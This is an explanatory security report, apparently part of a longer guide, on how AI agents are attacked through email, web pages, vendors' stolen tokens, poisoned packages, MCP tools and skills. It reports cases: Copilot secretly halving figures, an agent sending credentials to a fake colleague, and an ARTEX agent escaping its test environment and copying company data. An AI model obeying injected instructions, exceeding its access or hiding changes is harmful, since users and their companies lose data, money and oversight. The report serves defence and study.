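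They tried several disguises, including a common encoding that Manus would have to decode with Python. The one that worked was an obscure way of writing JavaScript, a programming language, with only a handful of different characters. Manus ran the text as a program on its server, apparently while trying to decode it to display the email. It warned the owner only after the code had run.

An attacker who can run code on the agent's server can do more than one who can only add text to the model's context. The attacker no longer has to persuade the model, and the code can search that environment for anything useful, including any credentials for the owner's connected services. Salt Labs showed that an email could lead to running code, but it ran only a harmless statement and stole nothing. It reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find security problems,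 and the attack no longer works.

Manus had been open to a similar attack in 2025. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes a PDF that Manus was asked to summarise. Instructions at the end of the PDF made Manus open its own programming environment to the internet and then visit a web address containing the environment's password. Manus didn't ask its owner before visiting the unknown site.

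Many people now give agents this kind of access. TechRadar cites a 2026 survey by the security company Menlo in which 36% of consumers had let an agent into their email, 33% into their web browser and 29% into their cloud storage. Only 20% had connected a financial account, but an attacker who can read someone's email can often get into their other accounts.

### A browser agent in a logged-in session

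A browser agent works in the user's own browser, where she is already logged in to her accounts. The attack on Claude for Chrome that Constantin described required a second, hostile browser extension. Zenity Labs' *Account Takeover via Claude in Chrome* describes an attack on the same product that needed only an email and a user who asked Claude to summarise her recent messages.

The email contained text that imitated turns of the conversation, and Claude couldn't distinguish it from what the user had said. The text included a request for a small, routine programming step using a software package. Claude used its tool for running code in the open web page to load the package from a server that the researchers controlled. The package ran the researchers' code, then returned the expected result. Neither the user nor Claude had any sign that something was wrong.

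From then on the attack did not depend on the model. The researchers' code ran in a browser that was logged in to Gmail, so it could read new mail. Many services let a user log in or reset a password with a one-time code or link sent by email. The researchers' code triggered such an email, read it when it arrived and used it to get into the account. The researchers took over accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai this way. For the Slack attack, a second copy of Claude, running on their own server, filled in the sign-in form and clicked through the test meant to keep bots out.

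The Claude.ai account was the most valuable of the three. It gave access to the user's past conversations, her uploaded files and every connector she had authorised, which might include Google Drive, Calendar and GitHub. If the clerk used such an agent, a supplier's email could harm her company far more than a bad price comparison would. Her mailbox is the recovery address for her other work accounts, which are not listed among the agent's connectors.

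### Damage that outlasts the email

Måløy's attack on Word aimed to falsify a document, so it did not need a way to send data out. Copilot halved every financial figure in the report it was drafting. It also copied the hidden instructions into the new file in small white text, and did not tell the user about either change.

The copied instructions made the attack hard to trace. In a second test, Måløy removed the original document and gave Copilot only the infected report as a source for the next quarter's report. Copilot halved those figures too and added the instructions again. The only source was now an ordinary internal document from a colleague, so a rule that treats internal files as safe would have let it through. The instructions spread only when someone uses an infected file in another draft, but staff routinely reuse last quarter's report.

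Microsoft responded to Måløy's report by blocking the original wording and moving Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy changed the instructions, and the full attack worked the next day on GPT-5.6. He could still reproduce this type of attack when he published on 28 July 2026, 144 days after his first report. His account describes no use of it by criminals.

A hostile web page can also plant instructions that stay in an agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that Varonis built a page that added instructions to Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. Changing the user's password or logging out everywhere didn't remove them, because they didn't depend on a stolen login. Microsoft has patched the flaws Varonis used.

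### How much of this is crime?

Researchers carried out every attack described so far in this section. The best evidence about what other people do comes from the public web, where anyone can look for planted instructions.

In April 2026, Google published a study of prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. The team searched for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI", used Google's Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, advice to AI summarisers, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One page was designed to trap agents by sending them endless text.

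A small number tried to steal data, and several tried to make an agent delete its user's files. Google judged these attempts crude. It found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025 and concluded that attackers weren't yet using them at scale. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be small. The search would also have missed attacks with unusual wording and most social media.

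In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. A few templates accounted for most of the injections. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, so they were meant for machines. The researchers then ran 5,200 tests on 13 models. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. Models complied less often when they also received the page's structure.

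The security company Forcepoint found ten prompt injections on live web pages. One contained complete instructions for an agent to make a $5,000 PayPal payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought that templates shared between sites suggested organised tools.

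In July 2026, the security company Zscaler found a site that offered a fake Python software library and hid instructions telling agents to pay a licence fee in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that 4 of 26 models paid when Zscaler tested them in a sandbox. One of the four was Gemini 3 Flash, so the failures weren't confined to old models. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount the site requested, so there is no confirmed victim.

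Criminals are also selling prompt injection tools. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the security company Proofpoint had seen sellers on closed forums develop these tools and advertise them by subscription. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, covered the same development in August. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) cites a Bitsight study of 16 criminal forums, in which mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67% between February and August. That figure combines three subjects, and forum members may discuss agents because they use them for their own work. An advertisement also doesn't show that anyone has bought the tool, so the forums are good evidence that criminals are interested in these attacks but poor evidence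 that they have stolen anything with them.

None of these studies counts successful thefts from agents in everyday use. They also include little about email, which outsiders can't search. An instruction hidden in an invoice emailed to one clerk wouldn't appear in a web archive, and if it led to a theft, the company might never notice.

The closest thing to a live measurement is a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant was built on OpenClaw, an agent program, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against following instructions in emails. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally skilful, this result would put the true success rate below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence.

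They weren't, and Irarrázaval's account, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, explains why the result is less comforting than it looks. Most of the attacks he saw were single messages with no follow-up, and the assistant didn't answer every email, so attackers learned little from their failures. He thought a patient attacker who exchanged twenty emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than one who sent twenty variations at once. He also tested only one model, Anthropic's most capable at the time, and suspected that smaller models would have done worse.

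## How do attackers reach a target through the people and vendors it works with?

Most of the attacks described so far began with a stranger's message or web page, but an attacker can also go through someone the clerk's company already trusts. They can take over a supplier's mailbox and write to her from it, or break into a software company that holds tokens for her accounts and use the tokens. The mailbox attack works only if the clerk or her assistant believes the message. The token attack can work without anyone at her company making a mistake that day, because the approval that lets the attacker in may be a year old.

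### A message from the supplier's real mailbox

Mail systems have checks against forged senders. With SPF, a common standard, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, another common standard, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can verify. If receiving servers reject mail that fails these checks, it is hard for a stranger to forge an address at the castings supplier.

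The checks verify which domain a message came from, but not who wrote it. If an attacker has logged in to the sales manager's mailbox, the supplier's own server sends and signs the message, so every check passes.

An attacker who controls a supplier's mailbox can read everything in it, wait until an invoice is due, and then write in the existing thread that the supplier has changed banks. If the customer's clerk replies to ask whether this is true, the attacker answers. The clerk can find out only by another route, such as a phone number she had before the thread began. Investigators call this kind of fraud business email compromise, and it is older than AI agents.

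The fraud could deceive an assistant as well as a person. The attacker may not need a hidden instruction, since Fei and colleagues found that a false account number presented as plain data was enough to mislead a permission checker. Allowing the assistant to write only to addresses it has dealt with before would not help here, because the castings supplier's address is one of them.

Criminals can rent phishing tools to take over mailboxes. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that phishing linked to Tycoon2FA, a platform that rented out such tools, fell by 92% from its earlier average after an operation against the platform in March. The figure counts phishing messages from one service, so it doesn't measure how many business mailboxes criminals still control.

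### How an agent treats a false colleague

In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the security company Varonis tested an easier version of this attack, in which the attacker claimed to be a colleague but wrote from the wrong address. The agent, called Pinchy and built on OpenClaw, monitored a Gmail inbox in a company account. The researchers filled the inbox with invented but realistic material, including cloud credentials, customer records, calendar invitations and conversations with colleagues. They ran Pinchy on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and under two sets of standing instructions. The strict set told it to verify a sender's identity before acting on a sensitive request.

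| What the email asked for | Generic instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a test system, for "Dan", the team lead, during an emergency | Sent the credentials | Sent the credentials |
| This week's customer export, for a presentation | Sent the export | Sent the export |
| A click on a link to claim a $100 gift card | Opened the page and entered invented credentials, then refused | Refused at once |
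| Approval for a malicious app posing as a timesheet service | Investigated the link and refused | Refused |

"Dan" wrote from an outside Gmail account. Pinchy searched the mailbox and sent him the cloud access keys, database passwords and login details for internal machines that it found, all in plain text. The customer export listed 247 companies with their contacts and contract dates.

Varonis's researchers concluded that Pinchy had put solving the emergency ahead of checking who was asking. Urgency can't be the whole explanation, because a casual request for the customer export also succeeded. In reasoning written afterwards, Pinchy acknowledged that it had broken the rule. A model's later account of a mistake is weak evidence of its cause, but this one suggests that the agent could recognise the rule and still not apply it in time.

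Pinchy was much better at detecting technical deception. In the timesheet test, it extracted the address Google would send the user to after approval, visited it, and decided the site was suspicious. Varonis reports that both models also consistently recognised messages impersonating companies such as Microsoft and Google. They had more trouble judging whether a colleague would make a particular request, which a human employee often knows from experience.

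Varonis, which sells data protection, tested only one agent in four scenarios. It doesn't say how many times it ran each, so it gives no attack success rate. The results contrast with Irarrázaval's public challenge, in which 6,000 emails failed to get a secret out of another OpenClaw assistant. That assistant ran on a different model and had rules against following instructions in emails. Varonis's agent worked in an office inbox, where acting on a colleague's request could be part of the job. The clerk's assistant is closer to Varonis's agent.

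A hijacked mailbox would be harder for an agent to detect than "Dan" was. Pinchy could have noticed that Dan's Gmail address didn't match the company's own, but a message from the real team lead's account would have come from the right address. A deceived agent can also help an attacker impersonate another employee because, as Varonis points out, it can send mail inside the company from a trusted account. If an attacker controlled what the clerk's assistant writes, her colleagues and her other suppliers would receive the attacker's messages from her real address.

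### Entering with a vendor's token

An attacker who breaches one vendor can find OAuth tokens for many accounts. Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel Context.ai incident means for you* that an application keeps its users' tokens on its own servers. A vendor with ten thousand users may therefore hold tokens that give access to ten thousand accounts.

A second login factor usually doesn't stop a thief who has copied a token, because the user completed that step when she approved the application. Her company's staff may see nothing unusual, since they expect the application to read her files.

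### Vercel and Context.ai

In April 2026, an attack of this kind reached Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers. It began at Context.ai, a much smaller company that made an AI office tool. Two of the main sources are Vercel's bulletin (2026), which it updated until October, and Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Each company has an interest in how readers divide the blame.

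1. **An employee connects the tool.** Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. Its agents could build documents and presentations, and could also take actions in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer.
2. **Malware infects Context.ai.** Trend Micro, a security company, dates the start of the intrusion to about February 2026, when Lumma Stealer infected a computer at Context.ai. Lumma is an infostealer, a program that copies saved passwords and login sessions.
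3. **The attacker takes the tokens.** An intruder got into Context.ai's servers on Amazon's cloud. Context.ai noticed in March, hired the security company CrowdStrike, informed one customer and closed the servers. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens before the servers closed.
4. **The attacker enters the employee's Google account.** Context.ai says the intruder appears to have used one of the tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's mail and documents.
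5. **The attacker moves into Vercel.** From the Google account, the attacker got into the employee's Vercel account, and from there into internal systems. Vercel doesn't explain how the Google account led to the Vercel one. Zenity Labs' takeover of accounts through one-time codes sent by email shows one way it could happen.
6. **The attacker reads customers' secrets.** Inside, the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings that an application needs when it runs. These often include database passwords and keys for other services.

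Vercel encrypts all these variables in storage, but customers could also mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading its value back. The system would decrypt unmarked variables for someone with sufficient access, which the attacker had. Vercel calls the exposed values "non-sensitive" because they were not marked, but they could still include keys and passwords. The company told customers to treat any such secrets as potentially exposed.

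Vercel also publishes software packages that developers around the world install, including the web framework Next.js. An attacker who tampered with one could have reached people who had never used Vercel's hosting. Vercel checked with GitHub, Microsoft and two other companies and found no sign of tampering.

Parts of this account are uncertain. Neither company's statement mentions malware. According to TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* (2026), the malware claim is based on research by Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, which called the February infection a likely origin of the breach. Trend Micro initially dated the start of the breach to June 2024, and some early reports still give that year.

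The attacker's identity is also in dispute, and the attribution to ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, is weak. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) reports that someone using the group's name claimed the attack and offered the data for $2 million. IT Brew's *Vercel breach indicates larger issue of outdated security* (2026) treats the group's responsibility as fact. But ITPro's *Everything we know about the Vercel data breach so far* quotes Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, who thought the seller was probably an imposter. Borecraft (2026), a minor site, reports that the real group denied involvement. Vercel called the attacker highly sophisticated but named nobody.

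Context.ai and Vercel emphasise different failures. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant broad permissions in Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel stresses that the compromise of Context.ai's tool may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. Both accounts can be true, because the attacker needed the stolen token and the broad permissions it carried.

Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, so a review of its suppliers might not have found the weakness. An inspection like Pinchy's probably would have missed it too, because Context.ai was a real company with a real product. The clerk's employer could be exposed in the same way if a colleague once tried an AI tool, clicked "Allow" and forgot about it.

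### What other vendors held

Attackers had used the same method on a larger target the year before. Salesloft's Drift, a chat tool for sales teams, connected to its customers' Salesforce accounts, where companies keep records of their own customers. In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to read those records. Ted Shorter, an executive at the security company Keyfactor, told IT Brew that the long-lived keys that connect such services are "effectively just 'fixed passwords'".

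One affected customer was Workday, which makes software for personnel and finance departments. The attackers reached a small part of its Salesforce data, which can include the text of support tickets. Workday advises its customers not to put passwords in tickets, but it still had to search the tickets for passwords. A theft from Salesloft could therefore expose a password belonging to a company that had never used Drift.

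Several vendors that serve software developers reported breaches in the autumn of 2026. OpenCode, a popular coding agent, has a service called Console that lets a team share access to AI models. Console stores the team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google so that individual members never see them. This protects the keys from careless colleagues but also puts many teams' keys in one place. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that on 16 October an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was about to retire and may have taken the keys stored there. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users. It linked the attack to distillation, which means training one model on another's output and requires many paid requests.

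Two weeks later the hosting company Northflank told customers to assume that an attacker had decrypted all their environment variables. Users had already noticed strangers using their AI keys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). Northflank had not yet explained how the attacker got in or how many customers were affected.

Another hosting company, Zeabur, had lost the same kind of data in August. In *August 2026 security incident*, Lin (2026) traces the attack to a flaw in a service that one of Zeabur's users had put online. The attacker moved from there to the shared internal network, then to the platform's accounts, its Amazon account and the production database, so a flaw in one customer's service put Zeabur's other customers at risk.

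*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Trigger.dev, a vendor that runs background tasks for developers' applications, also disclosed a breach.

WorkOS, which sells login systems to other software companies, reported a breach in its *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). The intruder reached sales and support records, including names, job titles, account histories and excerpts from customers' conversations with staff, but WorkOS says there was no evidence of access to the login service itself. It warned that an attacker could use such details to make a fraudulent request look legitimate. An attacker with these records would have much of what the false "Dan" needed, without hijacking a mailbox.

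| What the vendor held | Vendors | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth tokens for other services | Context.ai, Salesloft Drift | Enter a customer's account as the approved application |
| Environment variables | Vercel, Northflank, Zeabur | Log in to customers' databases and other services |
| Keys for AI models | OpenCode, Northflank, Zeabur | Run models at the customer's expense |
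| Sales and support records | WorkOS | Write a convincing message to a customer |

A vendor can also hold administrative access to its customers' systems. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants (organisations' separate areas in a cloud service). The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) says the compromise "gave access to" that many tenants. The first account is safer to rely on, since the FBI alert behind the second only summarised earlier reports.

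### ARTEX and the market for stolen keys

The attackers in the ConnectWise case used ARTEX, an open-source program that runs a team of AI agents to break into computer systems. A developer known as Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. The operator sets a goal, a planning agent divides it into smaller tasks, and other agents carry them out with ordinary hacking tools. In October CrowdStrike reported that an attacker had used ARTEX to break into a South Korean finance company, and the developer withdrew the code. Help Net Security reports that people had made more than 12,000 copies by then.

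The best view of how attackers used ARTEX agents comes from Amazon, which runs a worldwide network of decoy servers called MadPot. Moses, writing for Amazon's security team, reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026 the decoys received requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' working memory. Some decoys imitated services that provide access to language models. An agent normally sends its working memory to the model at every step, which probably explains why the requests included the attackers' plans and results.

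In the largest campaign, the agents looked for AI applications left exposed to the internet. They extracted any API keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the stolen keys then paid for the model use needed to find more. The operators told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order, to prefer companies' live systems to personal projects, and to grade each key by what it gave access to.

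The attackers favoured gateways, programs such as LiteLLM that pass an organisation's requests to several AI companies. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026) explains that one gateway can hold keys for all of them. The agents tried default administrator passwords and looked for half-finished installations, exposed configuration files and known software flaws. A competent human attacker could also find these ordinary weaknesses, but the agents had the advantage of being able to keep checking a great many systems.

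The records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon could not verify every result and warned that the agents had not necessarily broken into all of them. An agent's report of its own success can be wrong. Amazon attributed the campaigns with moderate confidence to several groups linked to China, based on the language of the prompts, the time-zone settings, the choice of targets and the tools. Some instructions also excluded targets in mainland China.

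### What an attack costs now

Amazon's account suggests that attackers can pass much of the running cost to their victims. Attackers who pay for their own models can choose cheap ones. According to The Vanguard USA, the FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the main models on the attackers' ARTEX systems it had information about, partly because they were cheap. The FBI also warned that people with minimal technical skill could now run complex attacks on several targets at once.

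Cheaper attempts matter because most attempts fail. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker pays an average of *c*/*p* per success. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed. If an expert's time costs $2,000 per target, each success costs $200,000, and only rich targets are worth attacking. If an agent can make the attempt for $5, each success costs $500, and a small manufacturer or a vendor with a few hundred users becomes worth attacking.

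CrowdStrike's figures for one campaign fit this pattern of many attempts and few successes. Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them, according to Help Net Security. The true number may be higher, since investigators can't confirm every case. The agents reduced the human work involved, but an operator still steered them at important decisions. Google's researchers called the current use of such tools unsophisticated but effective.

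Attacks have also become faster. In one case Microsoft described, an agent searched GitHub for passwords and keys that developers had published by accident, used one, and was stealing data within five minutes. Staff would rarely notice an intrusion and cancel the key in that time.

WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) describes an intrusion that began with a security researcher's test rather than a criminal attack. The researcher was measuring how well the agent ARTEX performed when it escaped from its test environment and found the company's internal sales tool. The tool was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own computers. The agent first got in on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS noticed only after the copying had finished, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system.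 An independent firm matched the researcher's evidence to the company's logs, but the assurance that the data is gone rests on the researcher's word.

Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. Attempts against other technologies rose by about 80%. These are attempts on decoys, and one automated attacker can make thousands, so the figures don't imply nine times as many break-ins. The decoys also give a rough measure of how quickly attackers find new AI systems. The median time from Amazon switching on a decoy to the first attempt to exploit it as an AI system fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. If the clerk's company put an MCP server online in the morning and planned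 to secure it that afternoon, an attacker might well find it before then.

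## How do compromised packages, tool servers and skills get inside an agent?

The clerk's assistant depends on software that her company didn't write. If an attacker changes some of that software, the company itself installs the altered version, often as a routine update, so the attacker doesn't need a supplier's mailbox or a vendor's stolen tokens. Some of these attacks run code on the company's machines, while others contain only a few sentences, which the model reads and follows.

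### The parts of an assistant

Suppose the company's developer built the assistant herself, starting from a framework package that supplies the agent loop. She downloaded it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The package's maintainers can publish a new version at any time, and so can anyone who steals their publishing credentials. The same is true of the other packages that the framework depends on.

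The assistant reaches the model through a gateway such as LiteLLM, which handles every prompt and reply and holds the company's AI keys.

MCP servers connect the assistant to the mailbox and the drive. Some are packages that run on the company's own machines, and others run on the publisher's machines. Developers often find them through registries, which list thousands of servers contributed by the public. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) treats registries as a separate component of the system, alongside hosts and servers.

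The developer also downloaded a skill, a file of instructions for an agent to follow, in this case for comparing suppliers' quotes. Finally, she connected a hosted tool for tracking deliveries, which runs on a freight company's computers. The assistant sends it an order number and receives text in return.

| Component | Who can change it | What the clerk would see |
|---|---|---|
| Framework package | Its maintainers, the maintainers of the packages it needs, and anyone with their publishing credentials | Nothing, though the developer might see a new version number |
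| Model gateway | The same groups, and the company's own administrators | Nothing |
| MCP server on the company's machine | Its publisher, through an update | Perhaps a new tool name |
| Skill | Its author, through an update, and anyone who can edit the company's copy | The new text, if she opened the file |
| Hosted tool | Its operator, at any moment | Nothing, unless the assistant's program detects the change and tells her |

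### Code that runs before anyone uses the package

A malicious package can run its code during installation, when some package systems run a script from the publisher, or later, when a program imports (loads) the package. In May 2026, attackers added code that runs on import to Mistral AI's Python package. Microsoft found that version 2.4.6 downloaded another program on import and launched it on Linux machines, according to Tom's Hardware.

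A compromised package can also install a .pth file, which Python reads when it starts. These files mainly tell Python where to find packages, but Python runs any line in them that begins with "import". The attacker's code can therefore run whenever any Python program starts in that environment, even one that never uses the package.

In March 2026, attackers put a credential stealer in two versions of LiteLLM. In *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, Willison (2026) explains that version 1.82.7 hid the stealer in LiteLLM's proxy code, so it ran only when a program imported that code. Version 1.82.8 used a .pth file, so installing the package was enough. PyPI quarantined the package within a few hours.

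The copy of a package on PyPI can differ from the project's public source code, so a developer who reads the source may find nothing wrong. An attacker used a stolen PyPI token to upload two malicious versions of pantheon-agents, an agent package, directly to PyPI. The source on GitHub stayed clean, according to the security advisory on Averlon's site. The same thing happened in May 2026 to durabletask, a Microsoft package with over 400,000 downloads a month. StepSecurity, a security company, found that the attacker uploaded three malicious versions within 35 minutes and that none matched a release in Microsoft's repository.

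Attackers can also target developers' coding agents. Kurmi (2026), writing for StepSecurity, reports that in June someone used a contributor's compromised account to add configuration files to the durabletask repository. The files ran a credential stealer when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code. The developer didn't have to install a package or start a program from the repository. GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations.

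### The agent-framework compromise

Microsoft's Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, and its PyPI package, agent-framework, gets almost 200,000 downloads a month. On 17 November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of the package. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* reports that both came from the genuine publisher associated with Microsoft. A developer who checked the package's name and publisher would have found nothing suspicious.

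According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), the first version, 1.26.1, appeared at 20:35 UTC and the second, 1.26.2, at 21:08. Each installed a start-up hook. In the second version, the hook was a one-line, 23-byte file that imported the attacker's module. The module then ran as a separate background process. Both versions still used Microsoft's genuine core package, so agents built with the framework worked as usual.

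Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* reports that the malware searched the environment variables for names containing words such as TOKEN, SECRET or AZURE. It also read the environment variables of up to 300 other running processes, so it could take secrets from programs unrelated to Microsoft's framework. It copied saved settings files and the credential files of several developer tools, including Git and Docker.

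If the clerk's assistant had run on such a machine, the malware could have copied its mailbox token from any of these places. The attacker would not have needed to deceive the model with an email, and the theft would not have appeared in the assistant's log of tool calls.

The malware also tried to obtain new tokens. A program on a cloud server often doesn't need a stored password, because the cloud provider gives the server its own identity, which Microsoft calls a managed identity. The program gets a token with the server's permissions from a local service. Automated build systems, which test and publish software, can use a similar method. The build system issues a signed token identifying the job, and a cloud provider accepts it in exchange for access.

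Malware on the same machine can make the same requests. Both versions of the malware tried to get tokens for managed identities and for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, and the second also tried GitHub Actions, GitHub's equivalent. According to IT-Administrator, the targeted services included Azure's store of secrets and Microsoft Graph, which programs use to reach Microsoft 365 mail and files. A Microsoft Graph token would be useful to an attacker only if the server's identity had permission to read that mail or those files, but a company might well grant that permission to a server that runs an email assistant.

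These requests make recovery harder. Even if the company changes every password and key on the machine, a thief may still hold a valid token that the cloud issued during the attack. Deleting the package stops the malware, which had no other way to keep running, but doesn't cancel the credentials it has already stolen.

The malware compressed everything and sent it in one request to an address at webhook.site, a public service that developers use to test web requests. It labelled the traffic as diagnostic data, which many legitimate programs send.

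PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The second appeared two minutes later, which meant the attacker could still publish under Microsoft's name. The attacker had hidden this version better by restoring Microsoft's original start-up code for the package and moving the hook to a file with a new name. PyPI removed it after about eight minutes.

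The number of victims is unknown. TechRadar estimated about 150 downloads, based on the package's usual rate of 287 an hour. That matches the 31 minutes the first version was available, and adding the second version's eight minutes gives about 187. Neither figure is a count of infected machines, because one machine can download a package several times and some downloads are never installed. The estimate is still a much better guide to the scale of the attack than the monthly download figure that most reports led with. A single download by a build system with wide cloud permissions could do more harm than many downloads to laptops.

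Nobody has confirmed how the attacker got the right to publish. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that researchers suspect someone took over an account with that right. StepSecurity cautioned that the code only tried to get new tokens, and nobody has confirmed that any cloud service issued one. No group has claimed the attack, and GitHub's advisory doesn't link it to a known campaign, according to ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales*. Microsoft closed the framework's source repository as a precaution. At the end of November, it couldn't say when the repository would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

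### Instructions that need no code

An attacker can also put instructions in a component and let the agent carry them out with permissions it already has. A malware scanner that looks for dangerous code won't find any, because the instructions are written in ordinary language.

When an agent connects to an MCP server, it receives each tool's name, a description, and a list of the arguments the tool accepts. The agent adds all of this to the model's context so that the model can choose the right tool. Researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company, found that a description could also contain instructions to the model, a technique they called tool poisoning. *The Model Context Problem* gives the example of a tool that looks to the user like just a calculator, but whose description contains an instruction to read the user's private login key first and pass it to the tool as an argument.

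The freight company's tracking tool could do the same to the clerk. Its description might require each request to include the latest price comparison in a "notes" field. The assistant would fetch the comparison from the drive and send it to the server with the order number, and the clerk would probably still get the correct delivery date. The poisoned tool would supply both the untrusted text and the route for sending data out.

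A poisoned tool can affect an agent that never calls it. Its description is in the model's context with those of the other tools, so it can include instructions to use them differently. In *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, Alfred and Bob (2026) list this among the tricks their scanner looks for, along with characters that the model receives but a human reviewer can't see.

The MCPTox benchmark of August 2025 tested 20 agents against tool poisoning, using 1,312 malicious test cases based on 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers. The attack succeeded in 72.8% of cases against OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable model, and in over 60% against several others. More capable models tended to do worse, apparently because they followed instructions better. Those models are now old, and in Mellafe Zuvic's more recent tests, flagship models attempted a forbidden action less often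 than cheaper ones. Alfred and Bob cite a newer study of several agent frameworks, in which attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time without the frameworks' defences. The tests differ too much to show how far the risk has fallen, but tool poisoning evidently still works some of the time.

Skills are a more direct route because an agent loads them as instructions to follow. An attacker who writes a skill for comparing quotes could include a step that emails the result to an outside "archive". Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports on research by Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Noma points out that a company can log the arguments and result of every call to an MCP tool, but can't log how a skill influences the model's reasoning. After a theft, the company might know that the assistant sent the email but not which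 sentence caused it to.

Hidden instructions can also make an agent run an attacker's commands. In DockerDash, another case Noma describes, an attacker hid instructions in the descriptive data of a Docker image, a packaged program. Docker's AI assistant read the data while inspecting the image and ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine. Attackers have also targeted AI products themselves. Someone used a pull request to add instructions to Amazon Q's coding extension telling it to wipe the user's files and Amazon cloud resources.

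### Tools that turn hostile after approval

A developer may review a tool before connecting it, but its publisher can change the code or description afterwards. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

An early case was postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the main public index of JavaScript packages. It let agents send mail through the email service Postmark, but Postmark hadn't made it. The first versions worked as users expected. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an update had added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to an address the package's author controlled. Users had already given the package their email to send, so the author didn't have to deceive a model or steal a password.

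If the clerk's assistant had used postmark-mcp, her orders would still have reached her suppliers. The assistant would have requested one email to the right address, and the package would have added the second recipient afterwards, so a check on the assistant's tool calls would have approved each message.

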